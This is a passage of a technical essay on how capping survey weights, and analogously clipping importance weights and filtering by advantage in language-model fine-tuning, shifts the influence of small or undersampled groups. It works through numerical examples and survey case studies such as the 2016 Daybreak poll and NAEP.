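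The trimmed estimator did well when the outcome was pure noise, unrelated to size. It also did well when the average outcome was the same at every size but the spread varied with size, and 5 per cent of the values were outliers. When the outcome rose with size, trimming shifted influence from small units to large ones, which biased the estimate. The researchers conclude that this kind of trimming is seldom effective for estimating an average.

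The plain Horvitz–Thompson estimator had the highest average error of the ten, so full weights aren't a safe default either. It did well when the outcome was roughly proportional to size and badly otherwise. The best estimators predicted the outcome from the size variable and used the weights only to correct the predictions, or not at all. These methods require knowing the size of every unit in the population, or at least the total size, which is often impossible in surveys of people.

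The researchers also estimated the average number of pupils with free lunches in 7,171 Texas schools, using one sample of 200 schools. The true average was 325. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate was 321 and the trimmed estimate was 375, but trimming added only about 3 of the 54 extra pupils. The rest came from dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of schools. In this sample, the weights added up to only about 86 per cent of that number, presumably because too few small schools were drawn, so dividing by their sum gave 372 before any trimming.

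### One cut-off for many questions

Trimming often makes little difference because it affects so few people. Van de Kerckhove and her colleagues compared three rules in 11 countries, each with at least 5,000 respondents. No rule trimmed the weights of more than 85 people in any country or removed more than 1.7 per cent of the total weight. Average numeracy scores, which were around 250 to 280 points, changed by less than 0.1 points. The researchers looked only at results for whole countries.

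Fine-tuning can cap a much larger share of weights. In Baheti and colleagues' experiments, about two thirds of the importance weights were above the upper limit. The reassuring results from surveys that trim the weights of one or two respondents in a hundred don't apply there.

A closer comparison is an online flu survey in Belgium, analysed in *Prevalence and Trend Estimation from Observational Data with Highly Variable Post-Stratification Weights* (Vandendijck, Faes and Hens, 2016). Its 4,551 volunteers differed so much in age from the population that their weights ranged from 0.46 to 35.70. The estimated share of people with flu-like illness was 7.1 per cent with full weights and 5.1 per cent without any. Trimming the weights at 3 gave 5.6 per cent, which undid three quarters of the correction. Younger people were underrepresented and had the most illness, so higher weights went with more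 illness.

Nobody knows the true share. The trimmed estimate had a much narrower confidence interval (4.9 to 6.5 per cent, compared with 5.3 to 9.5 per cent), but the interval only measures random error. For a question on which young and old people hardly differ, the same cut-off could have given the better estimate.

Survey organisations usually publish one set of weights for all questions, so they can't adapt the cut-off to each one. Clipping in fine-tuning has the same limitation on a far larger scale, because a cap on a response's importance weight applies to its gradient for every parameter of the model. By analogy with surveys, the cap should do most harm where heavily weighted responses push a parameter in the opposite direction from the other responses, as in the earlier example of answer length.

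Statisticians can adapt to the question by limiting the product w · y of a respondent's weight and answer, instead of the weight alone. They call this *winsorization*. With a limit of 50, a respondent with a weight of 20 and an answer of 1 keeps the full weight, but if the answer is 10, the weight is lowered to 5. The weights therefore differ from question to question.

### Pooling groups

Other methods replace the fixed cut-off with a statistical model. They first sort respondents into groups, or strata, with similar weights. The fully weighted average is the sum of each stratum's average answer multiplied by its share of the population.

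Elliott's *Model Averaging Methods for Weight Trimming* shows that trimming amounts to treating the strata with the largest weights as if they had the same average answer. Suppose one stratum has 10 respondents who stand for 600 people and another has 20 who stand for 300. Their weights are 60 and 15. Pooling the strata gives all 30 respondents a weight of 900/30 = 30. This does no harm if people in the two strata answer alike, but otherwise it biases the result toward the second stratum.

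*Weight pooling* uses the survey answers to choose which strata to merge. With ten strata in order of weight, there are 512 ways to merge neighbours. The method calculates an estimate for each way and averages the estimates, giving more influence to the mergers that fit the answers better.

Elliott compared trimming and weight pooling with full weights on artificial populations with ten strata. In one set, the high-weight strata had almost equal averages, which favours trimming, and in the other their averages differed widely. With 500 respondents and very noisy answers, trimming at three times the mean had about a third less error than full weights in both sets. When answers within each stratum hardly varied, trimming's error was 76 times that of full weights in the first set and 416 times in the second. Weight pooling was much safer, with error between 30 per cent lower and 17 per cent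 higher than that of full weights across all versions and noise levels.

Pooling performed worst at intermediate noise levels. At those levels, the differences between strata were apparently large enough to matter but too uncertain for the method to detect reliably, so it sometimes merged strata that it should have kept separate.

### Shrinking group averages

*Weight smoothing* keeps the strata separate but moves their averages toward each other. In the simplest version, the estimate for a stratum with n respondents is

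λ · (its own average) + (1 − λ) · (average of all respondents), with λ = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

where σ² is the variance of answers within strata and τ² the variance of the true averages between strata. If σ²/τ² is 20, a stratum with 180 respondents keeps 90 per cent of its own average, while one with 5 keeps only 20 per cent. If those five respondents average 0.8 and the whole sample averages 0.4, the estimate for their stratum is 0.48. Gelman (2009), in *Discussion of “Weighting and prediction in sample surveys,” by R. J. Little*, agrees with Little that shrinking the averages in this way corresponds to shrinking the weights.

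Shrinking the stratum averages toward a common value works well if they scatter around it at random. It over-smooths if the small strata differ systematically from the large ones, because it treats a real difference as noise. More elaborate versions shrink the averages toward a straight line or a flexible curve, which allows for a trend, for instance with age.

Vandendijck and colleagues compared these versions on artificial populations with 18 strata. Each sample had 5,000 respondents, but the smallest stratum had only 10. The table shows the mean squared error, multiplied by 10,000, for three patterns of true averages. The last column shows how often a nominal 95 per cent interval contained the true value under the curved pattern.

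| Method | Equal averages | Straight line | Curve | Coverage, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 1.70 | 1.16 | 1.88 | 93% |
| Trimmed at 3 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 5.61 | 24% |
| Shrunk to a common value | 0.47 | 1.01 | 4.64 | 51% |
| Shrunk to a straight line | 0.48 | 0.30 | 8.35 | 20% |
| Shrunk to a flexible curve | 0.65 | 0.48 | 1.63 | 91% |

Shrinking toward a straight line was the best method when the true pattern was a straight line and the worst when it was a curve. The flexible version was never far from the best. For the Belgian flu survey, the flexible version gave an estimate of 6.9 per cent, close to the fully weighted estimate of 7.1 per cent, and its confidence interval was more than a third narrower. Shrinking toward a common value gave 6.0 per cent, probably because it ignored the trend with age.

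The researchers also tried adding back part of the difference between the actual answers and the model's predictions, using trimmed weights. This reduced the error when the model had the wrong shape but usually increased it slightly when the model was right. They recommend the flexible version with this correction, although it needs enough data to find the pattern. With only 150 respondents, it no longer had a clear advantage over the simpler methods.

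## What capped survey weights do to small groups

The tests above measured the error in an overall average after trimming, but not how much each group contributes to that average. The largest post-stratification weights go to people the survey reached too rarely, so lowering those weights moves the result back toward the sample's own make-up.

A cap on weights can also reduce the influence of a majority group. For *Getting the Race Wrong* (2024), Hopkins, Halm and colleagues surveyed voters before Philadelphia's 2023 Democratic mayoral primary. Black voters made up about 52 per cent of a random sample of earlier primary voters, but only 13 per cent of those who answered a survey advertised on Facebook. Weighting by race alone would give each Black respondent a weight of about 3.9. A cap of 3 would leave Black voters with 40 per cent of the total weight.

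Some large weights are mistakes. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), which runs the NAEP school tests, explains in *Trimming of Student Weights for the 2017 Assessment* that large pupil weights generally arise when a school has an artificially low chance of selection, which inaccurate enrolment figures can cause. Adjustments for non-response then multiply the effect. Capping such a weight can bring it closer to its correct value.

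### A group with a fifth of its proper share

Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of the population but only 2 per cent of the sample. Each member gets a weight of 5, and everyone else gets 0.9/0.98, or about 0.92. If 80 per cent of the group agree with a statement, compared with 40 per cent of everyone else, the true population figure is 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 40 = 44 per cent.

With a cap of 3, the group's share of the total weight falls to 6 per cent. If the excess goes to the other respondents, the estimate becomes 0.06 × 80 + 0.94 × 40 = 42.4 per cent. The table compares this with using no weights. Typical error is the root mean squared error, with the variance approximated from Kish's effective sample size.

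| | No weights | Capped at 3 | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share of total weight | 2% | 6% | 10% |
| Estimated agreement | 40.8% | 42.4% | 44% |
| Effective sample size per 1,000 | 1,000 | 925 | 754 |
| Typical error, 100 respondents | 5.9 points | 5.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Typical error, 1,000 respondents | 3.6 points | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |

Trimming helps slightly with 100 respondents but does harm with 1,000. By Kish's formula, trimmed and full weights are equally accurate at about 245 respondents. The formula overstates the noise here because it doesn't account for full weights fixing the group's share at 10 per cent. If every sample contains exactly 2 per cent from the group, the two are equally accurate at about 130.

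The bias of 1.6 points is the lost share (4 per cent) times the difference in agreement (40 points). The lost share grows as coverage gets worse. Under a cap of 3, a group with a weight of 5 keeps three fifths of its proper share, while one with a weight of 20 keeps less than a sixth.

The group's own average stays at 80 per cent, because its members all have the same weight as each other, both before and after trimming. A table of results by group would therefore not show the problem.

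When weights differ within the group, a cap can change the group's own average. Suppose half of its sampled members are young, with a weight of 8, and half are older, with a weight of 2. If 90 per cent of the young members and 40 per cent of the older ones agree, the group's average is again 80 per cent. A cap of 3 lowers only the young members' weights. If the excess weight goes to people outside the group, the group's average falls to 70 per cent and its share of the total weight to 5 per cent, so the overall estimate drops to 41.5 per cent.

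### One respondent in the Daybreak poll

In 2016, the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times ran the Daybreak poll, which repeatedly asked a panel of about 3,000 people how they expected to vote in the US presidential election. It usually showed Donald Trump ahead, while other major polls had Hillary Clinton ahead.

The Daybreak Poll's pollsters adjusted the weights until the sample matched the population on race, sex, age, education, household size, income and reported vote in 2012. Some categories were narrow, such as men aged 18 to 21, who made up 3.5 per cent of adult citizens. As Meijer (2016) explains in *Weighting the Daybreak Poll*, the pollsters didn't trim the weights. They accepted more random error to reduce bias, and skipping the trimming also made the nightly calculation faster and more reliable.

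That October, Nate Cohn reported in the New York Times on a 19-year-old Black panellist from Illinois who supported Trump. In a passage quoted by the statistics blog FlowingData, Cohn wrote that the man was sometimes given 30 times the weight of the average respondent and 300 times that of the lowest-weighted one. He alone could improve Trump's margin by a point and was enough to put Trump's support among Black voters in double digits.

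These figures are plausible. In a panel of 3,000, a man with 30 times the average weight has 1 per cent of the total weight. Black citizens made up about 13 per cent of the target population, so he had nearly 8 per cent of the weight of all Black respondents. The weighting gave young Black men their proper share of the poll, but one atypical person accounted for much of that share.

In *No, one 19-year-old Trump supporter probably isn’t distorting the polling averages*, the Los Angeles Times disputed how much this explained, putting his effect on Trump's support at "often less than a point". Another young Black man with a large weight strongly supported Clinton and raised her numbers when he took part. A cap would have reduced the influence of both men. The newspaper also recalculated the results without the adjustment for the 2012 vote. This generally shifted them by one or two points and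 changed the leader from Trump to Clinton in three of 14 weeks.

Arie Kapteyn, who directed the USC centre behind the poll, defended the decision not to trim, saying that trimming might have left the sample without the right balance of young people and African Americans (quoted in Gelman, 2016, *Mister P can solve problems with survey weighting*). The confidence interval widened whenever the man took part, so readers could see that the estimate was less certain.

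Gelman doesn't think this is enough. Cohn had also objected that Trump's support was consistently high, which a wide interval doesn't correct, and Gelman disputes that the weighted estimate was unbiased. He recommends fitting a regression that predicts each kind of person's vote partly from the answers of similar people, then averaging the predictions according to each group's share of the population. The young man would still count, but far less. Gelman concedes that this wouldn't help if the panel had too many Trump supporters for its demographic make-up.

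The final poll put Trump three points ahead, but Clinton won the popular vote by two. USC later found that the panel had too many rural voters. Correcting their share put Clinton one point ahead, removing four of the five points of error. The pollsters had drawn people equally from all ZIP codes, although rural ones have fewer residents, as the Los Angeles Times explained in *Today, Trump said the L.A.Times poll ‘did a great job. Shocking...’* (2017). Matching the panel to the census on age, race and sex didn't fix this, because rural white women, for example, voted differently from urban ones.

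So the weight given to the man in Illinois was a weakness of the poll, but probably not the main reason it missed. *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll* (Wang, 2016) reported that Ernie Tedeschi had reweighted the poll's public data before the election and got results closer to the polling averages. Tedeschi later told Data Skeptic, in *Everything I've learned about the USC/L.A. Times poll*, that he might have reached the right answer by accident. Jill Darling of USC pointed out that removing the adjustment for past votes would have left the rural bias in place, and correcting both would have greatly overstated Clinton's support.

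### When the sampled members are unusual

Weighting can correct how many people a group counts for, but it can't make the sampled members resemble the rest of their group. Suppose that in the earlier example 80 per cent of the whole group agree, but only 60 per cent of its sampled members do. Full weights then give an estimate of 42 per cent, and capped weights give 41.2 per cent. Both are too low, but the full-weight estimate is closer. If only 20 per cent of the sampled members agree, full weights give 38 per cent and capped weights give 38.8 per cent. The capped estimate is now closer, because people outside the group answer more like the group as a whole than its own sampled members do.

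Online opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up, often have this problem. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three of them and three randomly recruited panels against government data. Across 25 questions, the opt-in estimates were off by an average of 11.2 percentage points for adults under 30 and 10.8 points for Hispanic adults, but only 2.6 points for people aged 65 or older. In the random panels, the average error was below 4 points for every group.

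Some respondents counted as members of a small group may not have belonged to it. According to government data, about 0.1 per cent of US adults received at least three of four kinds of public benefits in a year. In the opt-in samples, 6 to 9 per cent of all respondents said they had, as did 16 to 19 per cent of those who said they were Hispanic. Pew Research Center suspects that many were answering "yes" to whatever might qualify them for a paid survey, and that they also lied about their age and ethnicity. If so, raising the weight of Hispanic respondents would give these people more influence.

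In October 2025, Dutwin warned in *It's Time to Be Honest About the Limitations of Nonprobability Survey Panels* of errors as high as 15 points for some groups. Dutwin runs a competing panel at the research organisation NORC, and the figure comes from an older Pew study of nine opt-in samples, *Evaluating Online Nonprobability Surveys* by Kennedy, Mercer and colleagues. The study found average errors of 15.1 points for Hispanic adults and 11.3 points for Black adults. The two least accurate samples were among the best at matching the population's demographic make-up before weighting. The most accurate one had also been balanced on political ideology, political interest and internet use, which may be why it did better, although a single sample can't establish this.

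The Philadelphia surveys show that the people sampled from a group can differ from the rest of it. About 73 per cent of the Black respondents recruited through Facebook had a college degree, compared with 16 per cent in the government survey that Hopkins and colleagues used as a baseline. Even after weighting by race, age, sex and neighbourhood, their online surveys understated support for Cherelle Parker, the Black candidate who won by almost 10 points. The error was especially large in heavily Black areas. Some of it arose because Parker's support more than doubled between the two rounds of surveys.

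### Trimming within groups at NAEP

When weights differ between groups by design, a single cut-off can lower weights almost only in one group. Suppose a survey's sampling rates give most pupils a weight of 10 and pupils at a second type of school a weight of 60. A single cut-off of 3.5 times the overall median would be 35, which would lower the weight of every pupil in the second group. If each group's cut-off were 3.5 times its own median, the cut-offs would be 35 and 210, and no weights would change.

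NAEP therefore calculates cut-offs separately within *trimming groups*. For the 2017 writing tests in public schools, it divided schools into those where more than 15 per cent of pupils were Black or Hispanic and those with a lower share. In each group, it lowered weights above 3.5 times the group's median to that limit. For an earlier assessment of twelfth-graders, NAEP used three groups: pupils at schools with many minority pupils, Black or Hispanic pupils at other schools, and the remaining pupils at those other schools. According to NCES, the groups are separate because sampling rates differ by type of school and by race or ethnicity.

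The method protects whichever group the survey design gives larger weights. If a survey samples Black and Hispanic pupils at a higher rate, their weights are smaller, so a single cut-off for all pupils would mostly reduce the influence of other pupils.

Trimming affects few pupils. NAEP trimmed the weights of 149 out of about 826,000 pupils in 2017, and about 200 out of 51,700 in 2014, according to *Trimming of Student Weights for the 2014 Assessment*. NCES's *School and Student Weight Trimming Adjustments for the 2014 Assessment* notes that unusually large weights increase the variance most when they belong to rare or atypical cases. It presumes that the lower variance from trimming outweighs the added bias, but does not test this separately for minority pupils.

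Giving each group its own cut-off doesn't by itself preserve a group's share, because any weight above the cut-off is still reduced. Scaling the group's weights back up afterwards can restore its share. NAEP's 2022 weights include an adjustment of this general kind called *raking*, which NCES lists after trimming in *Weighting Procedures for the 2022 Assessment*. Raking adjusts weights until their totals match known population figures.

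In the example with young and older members, the capped weights are 3 and 2. Doubling them to 6 and 4 restores the group's 10 per cent share. The group's average agreement is then 70 per cent, and the overall estimate is 43 per cent, up from 41.5 per cent before the share was restored but below the 44 per cent that full weights give. The young members still lose influence, but now only to older members of their own group. If all members had started with a weight of 5, restoring the group's share would have undone the cap.

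### Making group estimates add up

Trimming can also make published results inconsistent. In the first example, a reader who combines the group figures of 80 and 40 per cent using census shares gets 44 per cent, while the trimmed overall estimate is 42.4 per cent.

Favre Martinoz, Haziza and Beaumont (2015), in *A method of determining the winsorization threshold*, examine this problem for business surveys, where a few very large values can dominate a total. They limit the product of weight and answer, as described earlier for winsorization. Doing this separately in each group usually makes every group's total too low. These biases add up when the groups are summed, so the overall total can be much too low even if each group's error is tolerable. Winsorizing separately for the overall total avoids this, but the group totals then no longer add up to it.

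Their solution is to calculate both and then change the estimates as little as possible until they agree. If the overall estimate T stays fixed, a group estimate t becomes

t + q · t · (T − sum of group estimates) / (sum of q · t over all groups)

where q controls how far each group's estimate may move. If q is the same for every group, all estimates change by the same percentage. The researchers suggest making q proportional to the group's *coefficient of variation*, its standard error divided by its estimate, so that noisier estimates move more.

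Suppose three regions have coefficients of variation of 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and the overall total after limiting is 190.

| | Region A | Region B | Region C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before limiting | 100 | 60 | 40 | 200 |
| Limited separately | 90 | 52 | 34 | 176 |
| Same percentage change | 97.2 | 56.1 | 36.7 | 190 |
| Change depends on noise | 93.8 | 56.4 | 39.8 | 190 |

The last method restores almost all of what capping removed from the small, noisy region's estimate. The reasoning is that extreme values probably distorted that estimate most, so capping them probably introduced the most bias there. This is only a presumption, and the adjustment can't show whether the region's original estimate was right.

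### Capping weights and dropping people

Researchers who estimate treatment effects often remove people with extreme weights. They call this "trimming" and use "truncation" for capping, as Matsouaka, Liu and Zhou (2022) note in *Overlap, matching, or entropy weights*, so the same word can refer to either practice.

Dropping people changes the population that the result describes. In the example, dropping the group leaves an estimate of 40 per cent, which is correct for the other nine tenths of the population. With 1,000 respondents, 980 remain, and a typical 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 37 to 43 per cent. This excludes the true overall figure of 44 per cent, and more data would only narrow the interval around 40. Capping keeps the group's answers, but the result is correct only for an imaginary population where the group's share is 6 per cent.

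In treatment studies, a person's weight depends on their probability of receiving the treatment, given characteristics such as age and health. If researchers keep only people for whom this probability is between 0.1 and 0.9, the result no longer covers people who almost always or almost never receive it. In a simulation by Matsouaka and colleagues, the average effect was about 55 for the whole population, but between 66 and 76 under three methods that give most weight to people who could plausibly have received either treatment. These methods estimate the effect for a different group, and Matsouaka and colleagues recommend them partly because they define that group explicitly.

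Different rules for dropping people can also leave different groups. *Doubly-robust and heteroscedasticity-aware sample trimming for causal inference* (2022) applied several rules to data on smoking and lead in the blood. The estimated effect in the group left by one rule was quite different from the estimates under the other rules.

The effect of dropping people depends on how they differ from those who remain. Huang, Soriano and Pimentel (2024), in *Design Sensitivity and Its Implications for Weighted Observational Studies*, point out that if people with large weights also benefit most from a treatment, dropping them makes the treatment look less effective. In their study of support for Colombia's 2016 peace agreement, one cut-off removed only 3 of 1,123 observations and made the analysis considerably more robust to unmeasured differences between places. They advise weighing any gain in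 robustness against the change in the population studied.

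## When clipping or filtering lowers a user group's influence

Capping survey weights reduces the influence of groups the survey undersampled. Clipping importance weights in fine-tuning doesn't necessarily reduce a user group's influence, because these weights correct for how likely the behaviour policy was to produce each response, not for who wrote the prompt.

Suppose a group makes up 10 per cent of a model's users but writes only 4 per cent of the training prompts. A survey statistician would give each of its prompts a weight of 2.5. Importance weights leave the group at 4 per cent, because for every prompt x

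Σ μ(y given x) · [π(y given x) / μ(y given x)] = Σ π(y given x) = 1

The weights average 1 for each prompt, so they also average 1 for any group of prompts. Baheti and colleagues also treat the dataset's prompts as fixed in their derivation and reweight only the responses. Removing every cap would therefore still leave this group with 4 per cent.

Some developers use survey-style weights. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, weight human raters so that the pool more closely matches US adults on seven characteristics, including age, education and religion. They note that these weights express a demographic target "rather than policy mismatch". They mention clipping as an option when a few raters have very large weights, but clipping would reduce small groups' influence, as it does in a survey.

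Multiplying a rater's weight by the importance weight and capping the product could reduce the rater's influence even when the model has hardly changed. If a rater has a weight of 5 and their chosen response has an importance weight of 1.1, the product is 5.5. A cap of 3 then removes 45 per cent of the rater's influence, although the probability the model gives that response has hardly changed. Capping the importance weight before multiplying avoids this.

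### A group's share of the training signal

A group's share can be written as a sum over its examples:

share of group g = Σ (k · v · |A| · ℓ) over examples from g / Σ (k · v · |A| · ℓ) over all examples

Here k is 1 if the example stays in the update and 0 if a filter or mask removes it, v is the importance weight after any cap, |A| is the size of the advantage, and ℓ is the length of the gradient ∇log π. With an advantage filter, the baseline affects both k and |A| because it determines the advantage's sign and size.

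A group's share measures the size of each example's effect but not its direction, so a group whose examples mostly cancel one another out has less influence than its share suggests.

An operation changes the share only if it takes a larger fraction of the signal from one group than from another. If it removes a fraction L of the group's signal and a fraction M of everyone else's, a group that began with share s ends with

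s(1 − L) / [s(1 − L) + (1 − s)(1 − M)]

A group with a 10 per cent share keeps that share if everyone loses 20 per cent. If the group loses 40 per cent and the others lose 10 per cent, its share falls to 6.9 per cent. If the group loses 10 per cent and the others lose 40 per cent, its share rises to 14.3 per cent.

### Which examples draw large weights

A cap lowers a group's share only if the group's prompts, or the responses its members prefer, receive large weights more often than other people's do.

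A cap of 1 removes a fraction of a prompt's total weight equal to the total variation distance between the two policies, and higher caps remove less. This is because the weights' average distance from 1 is twice the total variation distance, and weights above 1 account for half of it, since the weights average 1. If the total variation distance is 0.05 for most prompts and 0.20 for the group's, a cap of 1 lowers the group's share of the total weight from 10 to 8.6 per cent. The survey cap of 3 in the earlier example removed 40 per cent of the small group's weight.

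However, a small loss in a prompt's total weight can include a large loss for one response. When a response's probability rose from 0.01 to 0.05, a cap of 2 removed only 3 per cent of the prompt's total weight but 60 per cent of that response's. If all of a group's signal came from such responses and nobody else's weights reached the cap, the group's share would fall from 10 to 4.3 per cent. This could happen when a group wants a kind of answer that the starting model rarely gives but that training has begun to make more common.

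The limit on the total also assumes that the behaviour policy produced the responses. In A-LoL, the responses didn't come from the reference model, and the filter had already selected among them, so the weights didn't have to average 1. About two thirds of them were above 1.9, so the average was at least 1.25.

Prompts in an uncommon dialect may not lead to larger importance weights. Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that nine language models predicted text in African American Vernacular English less well than the same content in Standard American English. But the models' own answers were about equally predictable after either kind of prompt, and importance weights apply to the answers. Clipping seems more likely to affect stored responses written in the dialect than fresh responses to dialect prompts.

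### When the prompt reveals the group

An advantage filter's effect on a group's influence depends largely on whether the baseline can differ between groups. A prompt's dialect or topic may reveal which group its writer belongs to. Yang could tell the two dialects apart from a model's internal state with at least 99 per cent accuracy, so a value network that takes this state as input has enough information to set different baselines, though it may not learn to do so.

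Suppose 10 per cent of examples come from a group with a mean reward of 0.4 and 90 per cent from other users with a mean of 0.6. Both sets of rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The group's rewards might be lower because its requests are harder, because the model answers them badly, or because the reward model gives the topic low scores regardless of answer quality.

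With one threshold at 0.5 for everyone, the filter keeps 15.9 per cent of the group's examples and 84.1 per cent of the others'. The group's share of what remains is

0.1 × 0.159 / (0.1 × 0.159 + 0.9 × 0.841) = 2.1 per cent

If the baseline for each prompt is accurate, at 0.4 for the group and 0.6 for the others, the filter keeps half of each set and the group's share stays at 10 per cent. If the baseline is accurate for the others but 0.1 too high for the group, the filter again keeps only 15.9 per cent of the group's examples, and the group's share falls to 3.4 per cent.

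The effect is larger when a method uses the advantage both to filter examples and to weight the ones that remain, as A-LoL does. The last column of the table applies to these methods. The table assumes equal importance weights and gradient lengths.

| Baseline | Share of kept examples | Share weighted by advantage | Share weighted by squared advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 2.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
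| Accurate for each prompt | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 too high for the group | 3.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| 0.1 too low for the group | 15.8% | 23.2% | 30.0% |

So a baseline that is too low gives the group extra influence, including from responses that are worse than the model's average.

Random errors in the baseline change the group's share less than a consistent error does. If the baseline for each of the group's prompts is equally likely to be 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, the filter keeps 15.9 per cent of examples when the baseline is too high and 84.1 per cent when it is too low. The average is still half, so the group keeps its 10 per cent share of the examples. But the filter keeps poor responses to some prompts and drops good ones to others.

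The consistent error lowers the user group's influence because of the filter. With fresh data and no filter, the error would leave the expected gradient unchanged, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored, as Zeng, Zhou and colleagues prove in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025).

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that when training gives old responses a weight of 1, a positive baseline adds a push away from the distribution that produced them. If the baseline is too high for one group's prompts, training adds an unwarranted push away from the stored answers to those prompts, good or bad.

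The number of examples kept can be a misleading measure of a group's influence when answers are scored only as right or wrong. Suppose the model succeeds on 40 per cent of the group's attempts and 60 per cent of everyone else's. The filter keeps only the successes, so the group has 6.9 per cent of the remaining examples. But each of its successes has an advantage of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the others, so its share of the signal is still 10 per cent.

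An accurate baseline preserves a group's share of the kept examples, but the filter may still remove the responses the group wants. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models and found that they scored replies in mainstream English higher even when the prompt was in African American Language. Suppose half the responses to the group's prompts are in its dialect, with a mean reward of 0.35, and the other half have a mean of 0.45. Both halves have a standard deviation of 0.1. With the correct baseline of 0.4, the filter keeps 31 per cent of the dialect responses and 69 per cent of the others. The group still has its 10 per cent of the kept examples, but fewer than a third of them are in its dialect.

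### Why the baseline may be too high for rare prompts

Many baselines use data from other prompts, which pulls the estimate toward the overall average. That average is too high for a group with low rewards and too low for a group with high ones. Rarity alone doesn't determine the direction of the error, but a rare group's baseline depends more on data from other prompts, and the group has less influence on the average.

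REINFORCE++ uses the average reward of the whole batch as the baseline for every prompt. *BASIS* (2026) notes that this may be a poor estimate for an individual prompt. In the example, the batch average is 0.58. REINFORCE++ doesn't drop examples below that average, but if a developer added a filter that did, the group would make up only 0.7 per cent of the remaining examples.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues propose a compromise, similar to the shrunken averages that survey statisticians use:

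baseline = (1 − λ) · (prompt's own average) + λ · (average of the other prompts)

They leave out the response being judged when calculating the prompt's own average. With many prompts in a batch and m responses to each, the best λ is about

v / (v + s), where v = σ² / (m − 1)

σ² is the average variance of rewards for the same prompt, and s is the variance of the true averages between prompts. In the example, σ² is 0.01 and s is 0.0036. With four responses per prompt, λ is 0.48 and the group's baseline averages 0.487 instead of 0.4. Adding a filter would leave the group with about 4 per cent of the kept examples. With 16 responses, λ falls to 0.16, the baseline to 0.428, and the group would keep 7.8 per cent.

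Their own method keeps the below-average responses, so its expected gradient remains correct, and the steadier baseline improved training on mathematics. A baseline that reduces noise well can still be a bad threshold for discarding data. *Designing Instance-Level Sampling Schedules via REINFORCE with James-Stein Shrinkage* (2025) derives a similar rule that pulls a prompt's baseline more strongly toward the overall average when the prompt has fewer responses. If a developer collects fewer responses to rare requests, the baselines for those requests will be the least specific to them.

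With a learned value network, it is harder to see when a group's baseline is estimated from other people's prompts. A group that writes 1 per cent of prompts would contribute, on average, about three of the 280 that A-LoL's network learned from, with a 6 per cent chance of contributing none. In that case, the network's estimate of the group's baseline would be based entirely on other people's prompts.

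It is uncertain how well such guesses work. In *Hista and Numca*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested PPO's value network, or critic, on about 1,000 mathematics problems. They estimated the true values by letting a 1.5-billion-parameter model finish each partial solution 20 times. On unseen data, the critic's average error was 0.161, compared with 0.164 when they used the average reward for each problem. After the critic trained on the same data, its error fell to 0.152. This is fairly reassuring for unseen problems of a familiar kind, but it is only weak evidence about a topic or dialect that the training data barely cover.

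There is better evidence of a consistent error on hard prompts. *Start Classifying* (2026) found that an ordinary critic tends to overestimate the chance of success when success is unlikely. On AIME 2024 problems, correct answers had an average advantage of +0.23 and wrong ones −0.60. With a critic trained to predict a distribution over values instead of a single number, the averages were about +0.46 and −0.46.

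With the ordinary critic and right-or-wrong rewards, a filter would still keep every correct answer, but each would count for less. If the true success rate is 0.2 and the critic predicts 0.5, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.5 instead of 0.8. With graded rewards, the filter would also drop responses that are better than average for the prompt. A group whose requests the model usually handles badly could lose influence in both ways. The experiments used models of 4 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and search tasks and did not compare user groups.

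GRPO avoids borrowing by averaging the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, so a prompt's rarity doesn't matter. But Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that this average is too high for hard prompts in the rounds GRPO learns from, where some responses succeed and others fail. For a prompt with a 10 per cent success rate and eight responses per round, the average in those rounds is 17.6 per cent.

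This doesn't reduce hard prompts' share of the signal, because the rounds that contribute nothing exactly offset the error in the others. With eight responses per round and no further adjustment, every prompt keeps seven eighths of its average signal, whatever its success rate. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the loss uneven. Compared with using the true mean and standard deviation, a prompt with a 10 per cent success rate loses about 30 per cent of its signal, and one with a 50 per cent success rate loses about 7 per cent. Yang, Chen and colleagues improved results by giving hard prompts more weight. The gain may come as much from the extra emphasis on hard problems as from correcting an error.

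Another option is to give each user group its own baseline. In *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) kept a running average of rewards for each group of users with similar preferences. On film recommendations, ten such baselines worked better than one for everybody. This supports the concern about shared baselines, although the comparison measured average performance and did not involve dropping low-advantage examples.

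### When the prompt doesn't reveal the group

Two users can send the same prompt and want different answers, and a baseline based on the prompt cannot distinguish them. Suppose 90 per cent of users prefer response A and 10 per cent prefer response B. The reward is the average approval, 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B, and the model currently gives each response a probability of 0.5. The baseline is 0.5, so A has an advantage of +0.4 and B has an advantage of −0.4.

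The expected gradient on B's logit is 0.5 × (−0.4 − 0) = −0.2. If a filter drops all examples of B, their factor becomes 0, the average factor becomes 0.2, and the gradient becomes 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = −0.1. Filtering halves the push against the minority's choice. The push exists because the reward is averaged over people who disagree, which gives B a low score.

By contrast, if the training data contain A and B in a ratio of 9 to 1, plain imitation of users' choices moves B toward a probability of 10 per cent and stops there. Without the examples of B, nothing would keep B from disappearing. The table shows the expected gradient on B's logit as B becomes rarer. The imitation and reward training columns have different scales, so their signs matter more than their relative sizes.

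| B's probability | Imitation, all examples | Imitation, B dropped | Reward, all examples | Reward, B dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.40 | −0.50 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| 10% | 0 | −0.10 | −0.072 | −0.0072 |
| 2% | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.016 | −0.0003 |

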